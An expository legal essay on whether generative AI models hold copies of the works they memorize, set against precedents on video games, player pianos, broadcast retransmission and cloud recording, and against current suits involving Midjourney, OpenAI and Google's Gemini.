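The formula is more useful for one passage at a time. The number of bits needed to specify a passage, given the model and the prompt, is log₂ of one divided by its extraction probability. If a model gives each of fifty tokens a 25 percent chance, the passage takes 100 bits, and even a huge number of samples will almost certainly not include it. A memorized passage with an extraction probability of 95 percent takes less than a tenth of a bit, so anyone who has the model and the prompt needs almost nothing else to rebuild it.

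When a model produces a passage once in a thousand attempts, random sampling contributes only about ten bits of information, little more than a byte. Nearly all of the information in the passage must therefore come from the weights and the prompt. Lemley and Cooper doubt that such a work is fixed because it comes out so seldom. They add that a systematic search for the most likely continuation can often find such a passage on the first attempt, which makes the rate in random sampling a poor guide on its own.

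### The blurry JPEG and its critics

In the best-known comparison, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang called ChatGPT a blurry JPEG of all the text on the web. His February 2023 *New Yorker* essay begins with a German construction company that photocopied the floor plan of a house. The plan gave the areas of three rooms as 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square meters, but on the photocopy all three were 14.13. The copier used lossy compression, which treated the three labels as similar enough to store only one, and it printed that one three times. Chiang suggested that chatbots' false statements are errors of the same sort, in which the model fills in lost detail with something plausible.

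The comparison would help AI companies if the blur were the same everywhere, because a sufficiently blurred version of an article may keep its facts but lose its wording, and copyright does not protect facts. But in a passage that Lemley and Cooper quote, Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that "not all parts of the JPEG are equally or completely blurry". When a model has memorized a text exactly or nearly exactly, the compression is lossless or nearly lossless. One quality setting normally governs a whole JPEG, but how closely a model preserves a work varies enormously from one work to the next, and nobody sets it directly.

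Other scholars want to drop such comparisons altogether. Lemley and Cooper discuss two of them and disagree with both. Matthew Sag, in *Copyright's Jagged Frontier* (2026), accepts that some memorization matters to copyright, but calls it a fallacy to speak of compression, because the word makes people think of MP3 files. Aline Larroyed goes further in *The Fallacy of the File* (2025), arguing that memorization is irrelevant to copyright because it is a metaphor and models do not store files. Lemley and Cooper also warn that technical labels can obscure the mechanisms they describe, citing Michiel Smit's *Metaphors We Judge (AI) By* (2026), a study of the rhetoric in these disputes.

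They reply that the objection is right about the everyday analogy but doesn't affect the technical claim. They accept that training is not like making a ZIP file, but argue that a model that reproduces a long passage from a short prompt does hold the information needed to do so. They compare this to legal terms such as "fair use", which lawyers keep using even though laypeople often misunderstand them.

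Sag's worry is reasonable as a warning to judges. A judge who hears that a model is a compressed copy of the internet may think that it contains every photograph in the training set, and the Chinchilla result shows why that does not follow. Larroyed's conclusion is much harder to reconcile with American law. The 1976 definition requires that a work be fixed in an object from which a machine can retrieve it, and it does not mention files. Arguing that a model is not a copy because it is not a file resembles the reasoning in *White-Smith*, where the justices decided that a piano roll was not a copy because it was not sheet music.

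*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, by Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, compares extraction from a model to reconstructing the picture a person is looking at from a brain scan. A computer can sometimes do this, but a separate system has to infer the picture from the brain signals. In their view, prompts and prior knowledge similarly supply much of the result in extraction. Lemley and Cooper answer that no second system fills in the content in extraction, because the model itself generates the passage. In any case, every JPEG needs a separate decoder, so needing one does not decide whether something is a copy. It matters how much of the particular picture the decoder or the prompt supplies.

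The strongest difference between a model and a music file is that the file gives the same result every time. Lemley and Cooper stress that even a lossy file opens as the same imperfect copy each time, whereas the same prompt may bring out a memorized passage on one occasion and not on the next. According to the 1908 opinion, the success of a player piano performance depended largely on the operator's skill, so the same roll could sound different from one performance to the next. But the roll always gave the same notes in the same order, while a model that samples may change them.

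### Two random files and the "colour" of bits

Someone can also split a song between two files so that neither contains it. A computer generates a file of random bits as long as the song's MP3. It then compares the two files bit by bit, writing a 0 into a third file wherever they match and a 1 wherever they differ. The third file also looks random, but anyone who runs the same comparison on it and the random file gets back the exact MP3.

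Neither file alone gives any information about the song. For any other song of the same length, some partner file would turn the same third file into that song instead. In the early 2000s the programmer Jason Rohrer wrote Monolith, a program that combined files in this way, to challenge the idea that copyright can attach to particular strings of bits.

The computer scientist Matthew Skala responded in a 2004 essay, *What Colour Are Your Bits?*, which used "colour" for a property that depends on where bits came from. A computer treats identical files as interchangeable, and no program can work out a file's colour from its contents, but lawyers care about colour a great deal. Learned Hand's two identical odes have different colours because they have different authors. In Skala's terms, it doesn't matter that Monolith's output looks random, because someone made it from a copyrighted song and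 can use it to get the song back.

Someone who sells both files of a Monolith pair together is presumably selling the song, because the buyer needs only a machine to hear it. It is harder to say what someone who passes on only one file has done. Either file can reproduce the song only when combined with the other, which is as long as the song, whereas a model that has memorized a photograph needs only a ten-word caption to reproduce it. In that respect the model is much closer to a JPEG than to half of a Monolith pair.

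## Video games: pictures computed anew each time

A JPEG shows the same picture every time someone opens it, but an arcade game from 1981 hardly ever shows the same sequence of pictures twice. Companies that sold imitations of such games argued that the originals contained nothing fixed.

A reel of film holds every frame of the film, but the chips in an arcade machine could not hold every screen a game might show. Twenty targets that can each be standing or destroyed make more than a million possible screens, even before the player's ship moves. The chips instead hold small drawings of the ship and the targets, some sounds, and a program with the rules for how everything moves. Dozens of times a second, the program reads the controls, works out where each object should be and assembles a new screen, which programmers call rendering. Each screen stays in memory for a fraction of a second,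 which is probably too short for the screen itself to count as a fixed copy.

Newer three-dimensional games store objects as shapes and calculate how they look from wherever the player is standing, so a tree on the screen may not match any picture in the game's files.

### Scramble and Defender

In *Scramble*, a game by the Japanese company Konami, the player flies a spaceship through six scenes while bombing missile bases and fuel depots. Its American distributor, Stern Electronics, sold about 10,000 machines in two months at about $2,000 each. A rival, Omni Video Games, then brought out a virtually identical game, also called *Scramble*, for several hundred dollars less.

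Konami registered a copyright in the sights and sounds of its video game instead of its program, and sent the Copyright Office videotapes of the game in play. In *Stern Electronics, Inc. v. Kaufman* (1982), the Second Circuit explained that a copyright in the program's text would not have stopped a competitor from writing a completely new program that produced the same screens. A computer can display a "4", for example, by adding 2 and 2 or by subtracting 3 from 7.

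Omni replied that the sights and sounds were not fixed, because they depended on the player. A player who missed too many fuel depots ran out of fuel and crashed, while one with better aim made the missile bases disappear. Omni used the same facts to argue that the display was not Konami's original work.

The judges agreed that the display varied, but held that a "repetitive sequence of a substantial portion of the sights and sounds" was enough for copyright protection. However someone played, the spaceship, enemy craft, bases and depots looked the same and the bombs made the same noise, according to the summary of the ruling in Patent Arcade's *Stern Elec. v. Kaufman*. The work was embodied in the memory chips, and people could perceive it using the rest of the machine.

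In the Third Circuit case *Williams Electronics, Inc. v. Artic International, Inc.* (1982), Artic had sold circuit boards that, once connected to a screen, played a near-duplicate of the video game *Defender*. Artic argued that nothing was fixed because the game created new images each time it ran, even if they were identical to the earlier ones. The court answered that a work only has to be stable enough for someone to reproduce or communicate it, and that *Defender*'s features "repeat themselves over and over". Artic also argued that the player became a co-author of what appeared on the screen. The court replied that much of the display stayed the same however the player used the controls. The "attract mode", a demonstration that an idle machine shows to draw customers, has no player.

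Artic's argument about new images closely resembles the argument that an image generator cannot contain a photograph because it computes every picture anew. If a program draws the same spaceship from scratch every time, an American court will treat the spaceship as fixed in the chips.

The trial court had found that Artic infringed the copyrights in *Defender*'s sights and sounds by selling circuit boards, which the court treated as copies of them. The appeals court also upheld the order against those sales. Artic did not dispute that its boards reproduced the game, so the case was easier than a suit over a model is likely to be.

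*Stern* adds that two programs with no instructions in common can produce the same protected display. So the difference between a model's weights and a JPEG of the photograph should not help an AI company.

### How much the player contributes

Artic was back in court a year later over boards that imitated *Pac-Man*. In *Midway Mfg. Co. v. Artic International, Inc.* (1983), the Seventh Circuit looked more closely at the player's role. The judges conceded that playing a game is a little like arranging words from a dictionary into sentences, where the author is the person who arranges the words, not the dictionary's publisher.

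The court decided that playing *Pac-Man* was more like changing channels on a television. A player cannot arrange the stored images in any sequence he likes, but can only choose from the limited number of sequences the game allows. The game "in effect writes the sentences and paints the painting for him".

This reasoning suits *Pac-Man* better than many later games. *Works in progress* (Tushnet, 2006) reports a talk in which the law professor Bruce Boyden asked whether a developer can still claim the display when players control what they look at and the order of events. Boyden noted that the law came from arcade games, where the developer had set enough constants and constraints to claim the display. *Let's Play* (Coogan, 2018) likewise asks how precedents that old apply to modern video games.

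### Map files that contain no pictures

The arcade chips stored drawings of the spaceships, but in *Micro Star v. FormGen* (1998) the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, considered files that contained none of the game's art.

Players of the shooting game *Duke Nukem 3D* could build their own levels and share them online. Each level was a map file, which told the game which objects to put where. When someone loaded the file, the game fetched the pictures from its own art library and drew the scene. Micro Star downloaded several hundred of these levels and sold them on a disc called *Nuke It*. The company pointed out that the disc contained no art from the game.

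Micro Star lost. The game's developer had not designed the new levels, but the map files described in detail what the game would show. The court held that this description was concrete enough to make the levels derivative works, in effect unlicensed sequels to Duke's story. Judge Kozinski added in a footnote that the files could be used only with this game. If another game could have used them to show a mousy man fighting saltshakers in a beige maze, he wrote, they would not have contained anything from Duke's game.

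Lemley and Cooper call the result a bit unusual, for the reason Micro Star gave. The decision still helps the owner of a photograph, because it shows that instructions for making a picture can infringe without containing one. A model's weights are arguably such instructions. They are also harder to defend than Micro Star's disc. The disc relied on an art library that its buyers already had, while the weights have to supply whatever a short caption leaves out.

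The map file also resembles a prompt, since it causes a system that holds the art to display it, so someone who sold prompts for getting protected pictures out of a model might be in Micro Star's position. But a map file specified a level object by object, while a ten-word caption specifies very little of a picture.

### A garden that would not hold still

AI companies can draw on *Kelley v. Chicago Park District* (2011), which the Seventh Circuit also decided. The artist Chapman Kelley had planted a large wildflower garden in a Chicago park, and when the city's park district cut it back years later, he sued under a federal law that protects works of visual art. The court held that copyright law did not protect the garden because it was not fixed. The judges reasoned that seeds and plants are always changing, and that a garden is "too inherently variable to supply a baseline" for deciding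 what counts as a copy of it. It made no difference that the garden changed gradually, because the obstacle was "not temporal but essential". Copyright could have protected a drawn plan of the garden.

Lemley and Cooper think the court went too far. Nobody can fully predict how a garden will grow, but the planting and later care largely determine how it turns out. People draw up garden plans because someone else can follow them and get roughly the same garden. Their criticism seems right. Under the *Stern* approach, a court would have asked whether a substantial portion of the garden recurred each summer, and with perennial flowers in set beds, it may well have.

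Even if *Kelley* was rightly decided, it fits a model awkwardly. The garden itself changed, whereas a model's weights stay fixed after training and only the outputs vary. The court also wanted a baseline because Kelley was claiming rights in the garden, and nobody could say exactly what he owned. A photographer who sues an AI company can use the photograph as the baseline.

The decision does give the company one good argument. If the same caption produces the photograph on one run and an unrelated scene on the next, it is not obvious which picture the model contains for that caption.

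### A planet and a word processor

Lemley and Cooper approach that problem with two hypothetical cases. One concerns *No Man's Sky*, a space exploration game with far more planets than any team could design. When a player arrives at a planet, the game generates it by algorithm from a set stock of content. No court has ruled on such a game, but Lemley and Cooper expect a judge to say that the planets a player has not yet visited are not fixed in it. They add that the question would seldom matter in practice. If a planet on the screen contained a creature copied from a film, the display would infringe whether or not the planet had already been in the game.

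The other case is Microsoft Word. Nobody would say that Word contains *Hamlet*, which the user has to type, or the novels that people will one day write with it. The law professor Pamela Samuelson made a similar point about ownership in 1986. She wrote that if programmers owned everything their programs could produce, the maker of a program that could write English prose could claim everything it might ever generate.

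From this they draw a test based on how much of the work a user must supply to get it back. A user needs only the name to retrieve an ordinary stored file, but must supply the whole work when using Word. The more of a work a small input brings back, the stronger the reason to say that the work was already there. The judges in *Midway* used an early version of this idea when they compared a player, who only chooses, with a writer, who has to provide the sentences.

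The input test is hard to reconcile with their answer about the planets. They describe the generation as partly random, but the game computes each planet from a number tied to its position, so a second visitor finds the same mountains as the first. Eight bytes are enough to pick out any of the roughly 18 quintillion planets. A player who supplies them gets back an entire landscape, so by the input test alone, every planet is in the game.

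Nobody had designed a particular planet before the algorithm produced it, so there was no earlier work for the game to contain. Suppose instead that the developers had adjusted the algorithm until one set of coordinates produced a landscape from a well-known film. Few judges would hesitate to call that a copy, even though the landscape was stored only as rules and a number. Training does something similar when it adjusts an image model's weights until a certain caption produces a certain photograph, though the engineers usually don't intend this. The input test is therefore most useful when a specific earlier work exists and nobody chose the input as a code for it, as someone could by measuring a toothpick in a specially chosen unit.

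### A short caption

Suppose a user types the caption of a photograph that the model has memorized, and the model produces the photograph from almost any starting noise. This is very like *Scramble*, because the finished picture is nowhere in the file, the software computes it on each run, and the user contributes about as much as a player pulling a lever. The parts that recur whatever the user does are the kind that the court in *Stern* treated as fixed. An engineer could point to the place in Konami's chips that held the spaceship, but nobody can yet do that for a photograph in a model. The statutory definition does not require a location, however, and Konami did not win because of one.

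The prompt "a dog on a beach" is different, because the result doesn't reproduce any particular photographer's dog. Here the model resembles a word processor in one respect, since holding the ingredients of a work is not the same as holding the work. The resemblance is loose, because the model does nearly all the composing, while Word leaves it all to the user. It is closer if the user uploads a photograph and asks the model to sharpen it slightly. The resulting picture is a copy of the upload, so it is no evidence about what the weights contain.

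Neither comparison works well when the photograph appears only once in, say, a thousand runs. The same moves in a game generally lead to the same screens, while a user who repeats a caption usually gets different starting noise. Lemley and Cooper picture a text model as an enormous tree in which every token is a fork. If the one branch that reproduces a book counts as stored in the model, they argue, then it seems all the other branches must be stored too, and there are more of those than atoms in the observable universe. A file that fits on one computer cannot contain them in any ordinary sense, just as Word does not store everything anyone could type.

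They acknowledge the weakness in this argument. The branch that leads to the book may have a one-in-a-thousand chance, while each of the other 999 results had perhaps a one-in-a-hundred-million chance and would probably never come up again. So something in the weights favors the book. They still regard what the model holds as a set of ingredients and not a copy. Researchers have measured how many attempts a real book needs, using *Harry Potter*.

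Random sampling may not rule out the presence of a copy in an image model. A secret level that one player in a thousand finds is still in the game, because the right moves always lead there. Similarly, the right caption and random seed will normally lead an image model to the same picture again, and the seed is only a short number. But this is true of every picture the model makes, so a repeatable result is not enough to show that the model contains a copy. The photographer also has to show that the picture existed before training and that the model got it from the photograph.

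## Hotel radio, Cablevision and Aereo: who plays or copies the work

A bar owner who buys a record can lend or sell it, and playing it makes no copy. In the United States the bar still needs a license to play it for customers, because the songwriter also controls public performance of the song. Most bars buy the license from a collecting society such as ASCAP, which acts for songwriters and music publishers. Congress lets small bars play the radio without a license, but that exemption does not cover records.

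If a music generator plays a protected song to its users, the songwriter may have a claim even if a court decides that the weights contain no copy of the song.

Under the US statute, to perform a work is to recite, render, play, dance or act it, directly or by means of a device. A performance is public if it takes place somewhere open to the public, or if somebody transmits it to the public, even if the people who can receive it do so in different places and at different times.

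A record involves two copyrights, one in the composition and one in the recording. Under American law, the songwriter's right covers any public performance, but record companies had no federal performance right in their recordings until 1995, when Congress gave them one limited to digital audio transmissions, such as streaming. The bar and an FM station therefore owe the singer and the record company nothing, while a streaming service needs permission for both the song and the recording. The British act of 1988 gives the owner of a recording control over playing it in public as well, so a London pub has to pay for both.

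### Restaurants and hotels

The 1909 act gave composers control only over performances "for profit." In *Herbert v. Shanley Co.* (1917), the composer Victor Herbert sued a New York restaurant whose hired singers had performed a song from his operetta *Sweethearts*. The restaurant argued that it charged nothing for the music. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument. Justice Holmes wrote that "if music did not pay, it would be given up," and reasoned that diners paid for it in the price of the meal.

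In *Buck v. Jewell-LaSalle Realty Co.* (1931), a Kansas City hotel had one radio receiver wired to speakers in its public rooms and bedrooms. The station it played had no license for the songs. The hotel argued that the station had performed them and that the guests only listened. Justice Brandeis disagreed. Radio waves make no sound, so the hotel's equipment had to turn them back into music, much as a phonograph does with the groove in a record. He saw no real difference between that and hiring an orchestra.

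The hotel also argued that it could not know in advance what the station would play. Brandeis answered that a hotel is liable for what its orchestra plays even if it does not choose the program, and that a business that tunes in to a station "necessarily assumes the risk" of infringing. An AI company that says it cannot predict its model's outputs is making much the same argument. Unlike the hotel, which turned on the radio itself, the company can answer that its users prompt the outputs.

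In *SGAE v Rafael Hoteles* (2006), a Spanish collecting society sued a hotel company that relayed broadcasts to televisions in its bedrooms. The EU's Court of Justice held that the hotel was communicating the works to the public, even though guests decided whether to watch and chose the channel. Merely supplying equipment would not have been enough, but the hotel had knowingly stepped in to give its guests access to the broadcasts. The court held that it made no difference whether a particular guest ever switched the set on. It also counted successive guests together as a public, although only a few people occupied each room at a time.

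The court also asked whether these guests were a new public, meaning people the authors had not taken into account when they licensed the original broadcast. That question decided several later cases about the internet. In 2014 the court held that a link to an article anyone can already read reaches no new public. In 2018 it held that a school did reach a new public when its website showed a photograph of Córdoba that a pupil had downloaded from a travel site. If the photographer had removed the picture from the travel site, the school's copy would have stayed up. A generator that puts out a memorized photograph is in much the same position as the school, because deleting the original from the web does not change the model.

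### Two buffers and a remote control

In 2006 the American cable company Cablevision announced a remote video recorder. Customers used an ordinary remote control, but their recordings were stored on hard drives in the company's building instead of in a box at home. Cablevision split its incoming channels into two streams and sent one to viewers as usual. The other passed through memory buffers, which never held more than 1.2 seconds of a program, while the system checked whether any customer had asked to record it. If two hundred customers had asked for the same film, the system saved two hundred separate copies.

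Film studios and television networks sued Cablevision for direct infringement only, alleging that the company itself had committed the infringing acts, and Cablevision agreed not to plead fair use. *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008) therefore depended almost entirely on what had happened in the machines and who had done it.

The Second Circuit first held that the 1.2 seconds data spent in the buffers was too short for fixation. The networks relied on *MAI v. Peak* (1993), in which a repair company's technicians had switched on customers' computers, which loaded the operating system into working memory. The Ninth Circuit had called that a copy because a technician could then read the system's error log. The Second Circuit replied that the Ninth Circuit had not considered how long a copy must last. An operating system stays in memory until someone turns the machine off. In 1998 Congress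 exempted repair technicians but did not change the rule that loading a program into memory makes a copy.

An image generator holds its half-finished picture in memory for several seconds, which is longer than Cablevision's buffers held data and much shorter than a repair visit. The two cases leave room to argue about whether that is long enough to count as a copy. Few plaintiffs will need to argue it, because most services leave lasting copies of the finished picture on a server and on the user's device.

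The harder question for the Second Circuit was who made the recordings on the hard drives. The judges held that the customer made them, because direct infringement requires some volitional conduct, and "the person who actually presses the button" supplies it. They compared Cablevision to a shop that lets customers use its photocopiers, and distinguished asking an employee to make a copy from giving a command to a machine that carries it out automatically.

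Playback was not a public performance either, the court held, because each transmission went to one household and came from that household's own copy.

Two qualifications in the opinion matter more for AI than the holding. The judges noted that Cablevision chose the channels but not the programs on them, so it had less control over the content than in its video-on-demand service, where it picked the films. They also left open whether a company could contribute so much to a copy that it would be directly liable even though someone else made it.

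### Aereo's antennas

Aereo built its business around the Second Circuit's reasoning and paid the broadcasters nothing. It kept thousands of dime-sized antennas in a building in Brooklyn. When a subscriber chose a program on Aereo's website, the system assigned that subscriber an antenna, saved the broadcast in the subscriber's own folder and streamed it from there a few seconds behind the live signal. No two subscribers shared an antenna or a copy.

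The Supreme Court ruled against Aereo by six to three in *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014). Aereo argued that it merely supplied equipment, like a shop that sells antennas and video recorders. Justice Breyer's majority opinion rejected this argument because of the history of the Copyright Act. The court had held in 1968 and 1974 that early cable systems did not perform the programs they relayed, and Congress rewrote the statute in 1976 largely to reverse those rulings. Breyer concluded that Aereo was so similar to a cable system that its use of individual antennas did not matter. He also held that a company transmits a performance to the public when it sends the same images and sounds to many people, even if it does so in separate transmissions.

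Justice Scalia, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, thought the majority had relied on Aereo's resemblance to cable television instead of applying a rule. He would have asked who chose the content. Customers of a copy shop choose what to copy and are responsible for it, whereas a video-on-demand service is itself responsible because it assembles the catalog. He compared Aereo to "a copy shop that provides its patrons with a library card", and suggested that the networks might do better with a claim of secondary liability, meaning liability for somebody else's infringement.

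The majority in *Aereo* said that its ruling did not cover remote storage or other new technologies, so Cablevision's recorder probably remains lawful and the buffer ruling stands. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, still required volitional conduct after *Aereo*. In *VHT v. Zillow* (2019), a case about photographs on a real estate website, it required evidence that the company had exercised control beyond running the site, had selected the material, or had started the copying.

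### Performance, copy or both

Whether an output counts as a performance depends on the medium. A song that plays in the browser as the service sends it is a performance, and the service also makes a copy if it saves the file. The Second Circuit held in 2010 that downloading a song is not a performance if no one can hear it during the transfer, so such a download is only a copy. Pictures and written text fall mostly under the separate American right of public display, which covers showing a copy of a work.

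A songwriter may also have an easier performance claim than a record company, because American law lets people imitate a recording.

It is less clear that the performance is public. Each user types a separate prompt and gets a separate output, just as each Cablevision subscriber made and watched a separate recording. After *Aereo*, that separation does not help a company whose model sends the same protected song to everyone who requests it. If the song came out once, for one user at home, the transmission looks private, and the songwriter would do better to sue over the copy. In European law the first question is whether the public has access to the work, so under *Rafael Hoteles* a service might be liable for a song that no user had yet requested. But the hotel's televisions reliably showed the broadcast, and if a song comes out only once in a thousand requests, it is hard to argue that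 the service gives the public access to it.

### Whether the prompt shifts responsibility

When a user types a caption, the software responds automatically, without any employee looking at the request. The AI company's best argument under *Cartoon Network* is therefore that the user, rather than the company, makes any resulting copy. A judge should ask what the user knew and supplied before accepting that argument.

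A copy shop's customer brings the book, and a Cablevision customer chose a named program that Cablevision was already sending to that customer under license. A person who types "a dog on a beach" and receives an image reproducing the dog from a particular photographer's picture has done neither, and may never have seen the photograph. Every detail that makes the output infringing came from the company that provides the model. Holding that user solely responsible would be very odd, particularly since copying infringes whether or not it is intentional.

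At the other extreme, someone who uploads a photograph and asks for a sharper version is using the service as a photocopier, and the company's legal position is about as good as a copy shop's. The disputed cases are in between. For example, a user who names a film character in a prompt is asking for that character but relies on the model to draw it.

Scalia's test is hard to apply here because neither the company nor the user chooses a particular work. The company trains on billions of works without choosing to offer any one of them, and the user only describes a result. On balance the company is closer to the video-on-demand service, because it decided what to train on and can filter the output, while the user cannot find out what the model has memorized. Judges who insist on a deliberate choice of the particular work may disagree. Going by Lemley and Cooper's account, no American appeals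 court had ruled on the point by the summer of 2026.

If the user is the direct infringer, the copyright owner can still sue the company for secondary liability. A company is vicariously liable if it profits from an infringement it could have stopped. Contributory liability traditionally covered those who knew of an infringement and helped with it, or who encouraged it. In March 2026 the Supreme Court narrowed contributory liability in *Cox v. Sony*, a suit by record companies against an internet provider whose customers had pirated music.

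### Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. against Midjourney

Midjourney sells subscriptions to a service that generates images and videos. Disney and Universal sued it in a federal court in California in June 2025. Radel-Cormann (2025), in *[US] Lawsuit filed by Disney & Universal against Midjourney*, describes their suit as the first by major Hollywood studios against a generative AI company. Warner Bros. later sued too, and the court joined the cases. The studios allege that Midjourney itself reproduces, publicly displays and distributes their content, and that it is also secondarily liable. One of the prompts in the Disney and Universal complaint is "Chewbacca, screenshot from movie".

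American copyright protects distinctive characters, so the studios do not have to match an output to a particular film frame. A new picture of Chewbacca in a pose that appears in no film can infringe. This makes the studios' output claims easier to prove than a photographer's would be, but it also makes the outputs weaker evidence that the model has memorized any particular picture.

Midjourney answered in August 2025 that training on the studios' works was fair use, according to The Express Tribune's *Midjourney responds to Disney and Universal lawsuit* (2025). Midjourney has since challenged the studios' evidence and their claim of contributory infringement.

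In the dispute over evidence, Midjourney wanted the studios to hand over every prompt that they or their agents had tried while preparing the complaint, and every output, including the failures. Tushnet (2026), in *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used*, reports that in June 2026 the court refused to order disclosure of prompts that had not produced anything in the complaint, and thinks the ruling also bears on fair use. Midjourney asked a judge to reconsider. It had a reasonable point, because the number of attempts needed to produce a character is evidence of who did the work. But Midjourney can study its own customers' prompts, which are better evidence of ordinary use.

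In September, Magistrate Judge A. Joel Richlin approved a procedure for Midjourney to hand over its training data. According to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026), the company has to copy all the images and videos it used to train versions 4 to 8 of its models into cloud storage that the studios' lawyers control. The studios should then be able to search for the originals of the outputs they complain about.

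Midjourney's motion on contributory infringement relies on *Cox*. Midjourney argues that an online service is not liable merely because some users infringe with it, and that the studios allege no affirmative encouragement (MLex, *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims*, 2026). The studios replied in August that Midjourney misreads the decision, and that it still allows claims that a company intentionally promoted infringement (Law360, *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*). Midjourney answered that the studios had strung together inferences and the conduct of third parties (MLex, *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims*, 2026).

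One weakness of Cox as a precedent for Midjourney is that an internet provider has no part in making what its customers send each other, whereas Midjourney built the model that generates images of Chewbacca. If Midjourney wins the motion anyway, the direct infringement claim will remain, and the case will depend even more on whether the company or the subscriber makes the picture.

In another ruling from the same federal district, in May 2026, a judge let Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. proceed with their suit against MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the video generator Hailuo AI. Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026) reports that the judge found it plausible that generating near-perfect likenesses of the studios' characters was both direct and secondary infringement. At this early stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' allegations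 are true, so the ruling did not weigh the evidence.

### The outputs in the *New York Times* case

The *Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in New York, where *Cartoon Network* binds the trial judge. The newspaper's complaint concerns two kinds of output. In the first, GPT-4 was given the opening of an article and continued it, apparently from memory. In the second, a chatbot connected to a search engine fetched current articles and repeated or paraphrased them.

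OpenAI told the court in 2024 that the *Times* had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get the long passages, and had fed the model parts of the articles. The *Times* said that it had simply used OpenAI's product to look for evidence of copying. Both accounts can be true. The newspaper's tests are good evidence of what the model had memorized, but little evidence of how often an ordinary reader gets a *Times* article from ChatGPT, which is what matters for damages and harm to the newspaper's market. The plaintiffs therefore sought users' conversations, and in late 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million of them with identifying details removed.

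Judge Sidney Stein refused in 2025 to dismiss the *Times*'s claim that the outputs were substantially similar to its articles, and later that year he refused to dismiss similar claims by other plaintiffs, as Lemley and Cooper record. He also allowed the *Times* to argue contributory infringement, reasoning that the companies had reason to know users were getting its text. He ruled before *Cox*, so the companies can now argue that knowledge is not enough.

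By the autumn of 2026 the combined litigation against OpenAI had reached summary judgment, the stage at which a judge can decide claims without a trial. The Copyright Alliance, an association of copyright owners, supported the plaintiffs with a brief almost entirely about whether training is fair use. If OpenAI won on training, the claims about outputs would not automatically fail, because a company can train a model lawfully and still produce an unlawful copy with it.

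### Dolphins in Lake Balaton

The first generative AI case to reach the EU's Court of Justice, *Like Company v Google*, is about articles that a chatbot looks up. Like Company runs Hungarian news sites funded by advertising. In July 2023, one of them reported that Kozsó, a Hungarian singer, still hoped to put dolphins in an aquarium beside Lake Balaton. Google's chatbot Gemini summarized the article at a user's request.

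Like Company sued under the press publishers' right, which the EU created in 2019, and claims no copyright in the articles. The right gives publishers the same reproduction and making-available rights that authors have, but only against online services. It does not cover single words or very short extracts.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025) lists four questions from the court in Budapest. The first is whether a chatbot communicates an article to the public when its answer contains text partly identical to the article, and whether it matters that the chatbot only predicts the next word. The second is whether training a model is reproduction, and the third is whether, if so, the text and data mining exception covers it. The fourth is whether the provider reproduces the article when the user's instruction quotes it or refers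 to it.

Google's best defense was that most of Gemini's response was hallucination (text a model makes up) and that the rest repeated facts, which anyone may do. Gemini had described a pool 25 meters long, 15 wide and 5 deep, holding 1,000 cubic meters of water. The article mentioned no such pool, and a pool of that size would hold 1,875. Google also argued that the answers reached no new public, since every internet user could already read the articles, and that the exceptions for temporary copies and for text and data mining would excuse any copying.

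At the hearing, a judge asked whether Google accepted that a model might have memorized text. Its lawyer conceded that this cannot be ruled out entirely with statistical systems, but said there was no sign of it here, according to Eunseo Hong of Courthouse News. He said the model "constructs text probabilistically" and does not retrieve stored passages. That description fits poorly with a service that had just looked the article up. The EU's reproduction right also covers copying by any means.

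Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges, gave a nonbinding opinion on November 3, 2026, and the judges have just begun to deliberate. The court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026), describes two ways such a chatbot can infringe a publisher's reproduction right. It can access an article unlawfully, for example by circumventing a paywall, or it can reuse the article's form of expression so recognizably that a reader no longer needs the original. If its answers systematically reuse the article's expression in this way, the provider generally also makes the article available to the public.

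Szpunar thinks the provider is responsible for these acts if they are inherent in its business model or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against them. The Court of Justice used similar language in 2021 about YouTube and other platforms that host users' uploads. Under Szpunar's second test, a provider can be liable for doing too little, whereas Midjourney argues that American law after *Cox* requires active encouragement. The two rules could lead to opposite results for the same chatbot and prompt. A Munich court had already held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for lyrics generated in response to simple prompts.

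Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, adds that Szpunar rejected Google's claim that publishers implicitly license the reuse of articles they leave open to everyone. But Szpunar thought the dolphin summary probably did not infringe.

The opinion is less helpful on memorized works. Szpunar called the questions about training hypothetical, because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on these articles, and advised the court not to answer them. He discussed them anyway, warning that he was sometimes offering "a provisional view only" (Szpunar, 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*). His provisional view is that training involves acts of reproduction, which the text and data mining exception generally permits.

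His test for answers also belongs to the press publishers' right. A photographer or songwriter who sues under ordinary copyright should not have to prove that the output replaces the original, because under *Infopaq* copyright protects any part that shares the work's originality. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law (2025)* argues that outputs a company offers through a public interface may fall within the right of communication.

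### What a jukebox has that a model lacks

A generator that plays a song on request can be compared to a jukebox in a bar, and the law on jukeboxes shows how arbitrary the rules about who performs can be. Under the 1909 Copyright Act, playing music on a coin-operated machine did not count as performing it for profit unless the bar charged for admission. That exemption lasted until the 1976 act replaced it.

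Comparing a model to a jukebox assumes an answer to the main dispute, which is whether the model contains copies of the songs. Nobody disputes that a jukebox contains records. They are lawful copies that a record company pressed and sold, so the only question is whether the bar may play them in public. An AI company that made the comparison would concede that the songs are in the weights, and those copies are unlicensed unless the company has bought permission. A copyright owner who made the comparison would first have to prove that the songs are in the weights.

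A jukebox customer also knows which song will play, because the titles are on the front and the button plays the chosen record. A jukebox can play only the records someone has put in it, whereas most prompts to a generator produce something that did not exist before. After a song ends, the bar has the same records as before, while a generator has usually left a new file.

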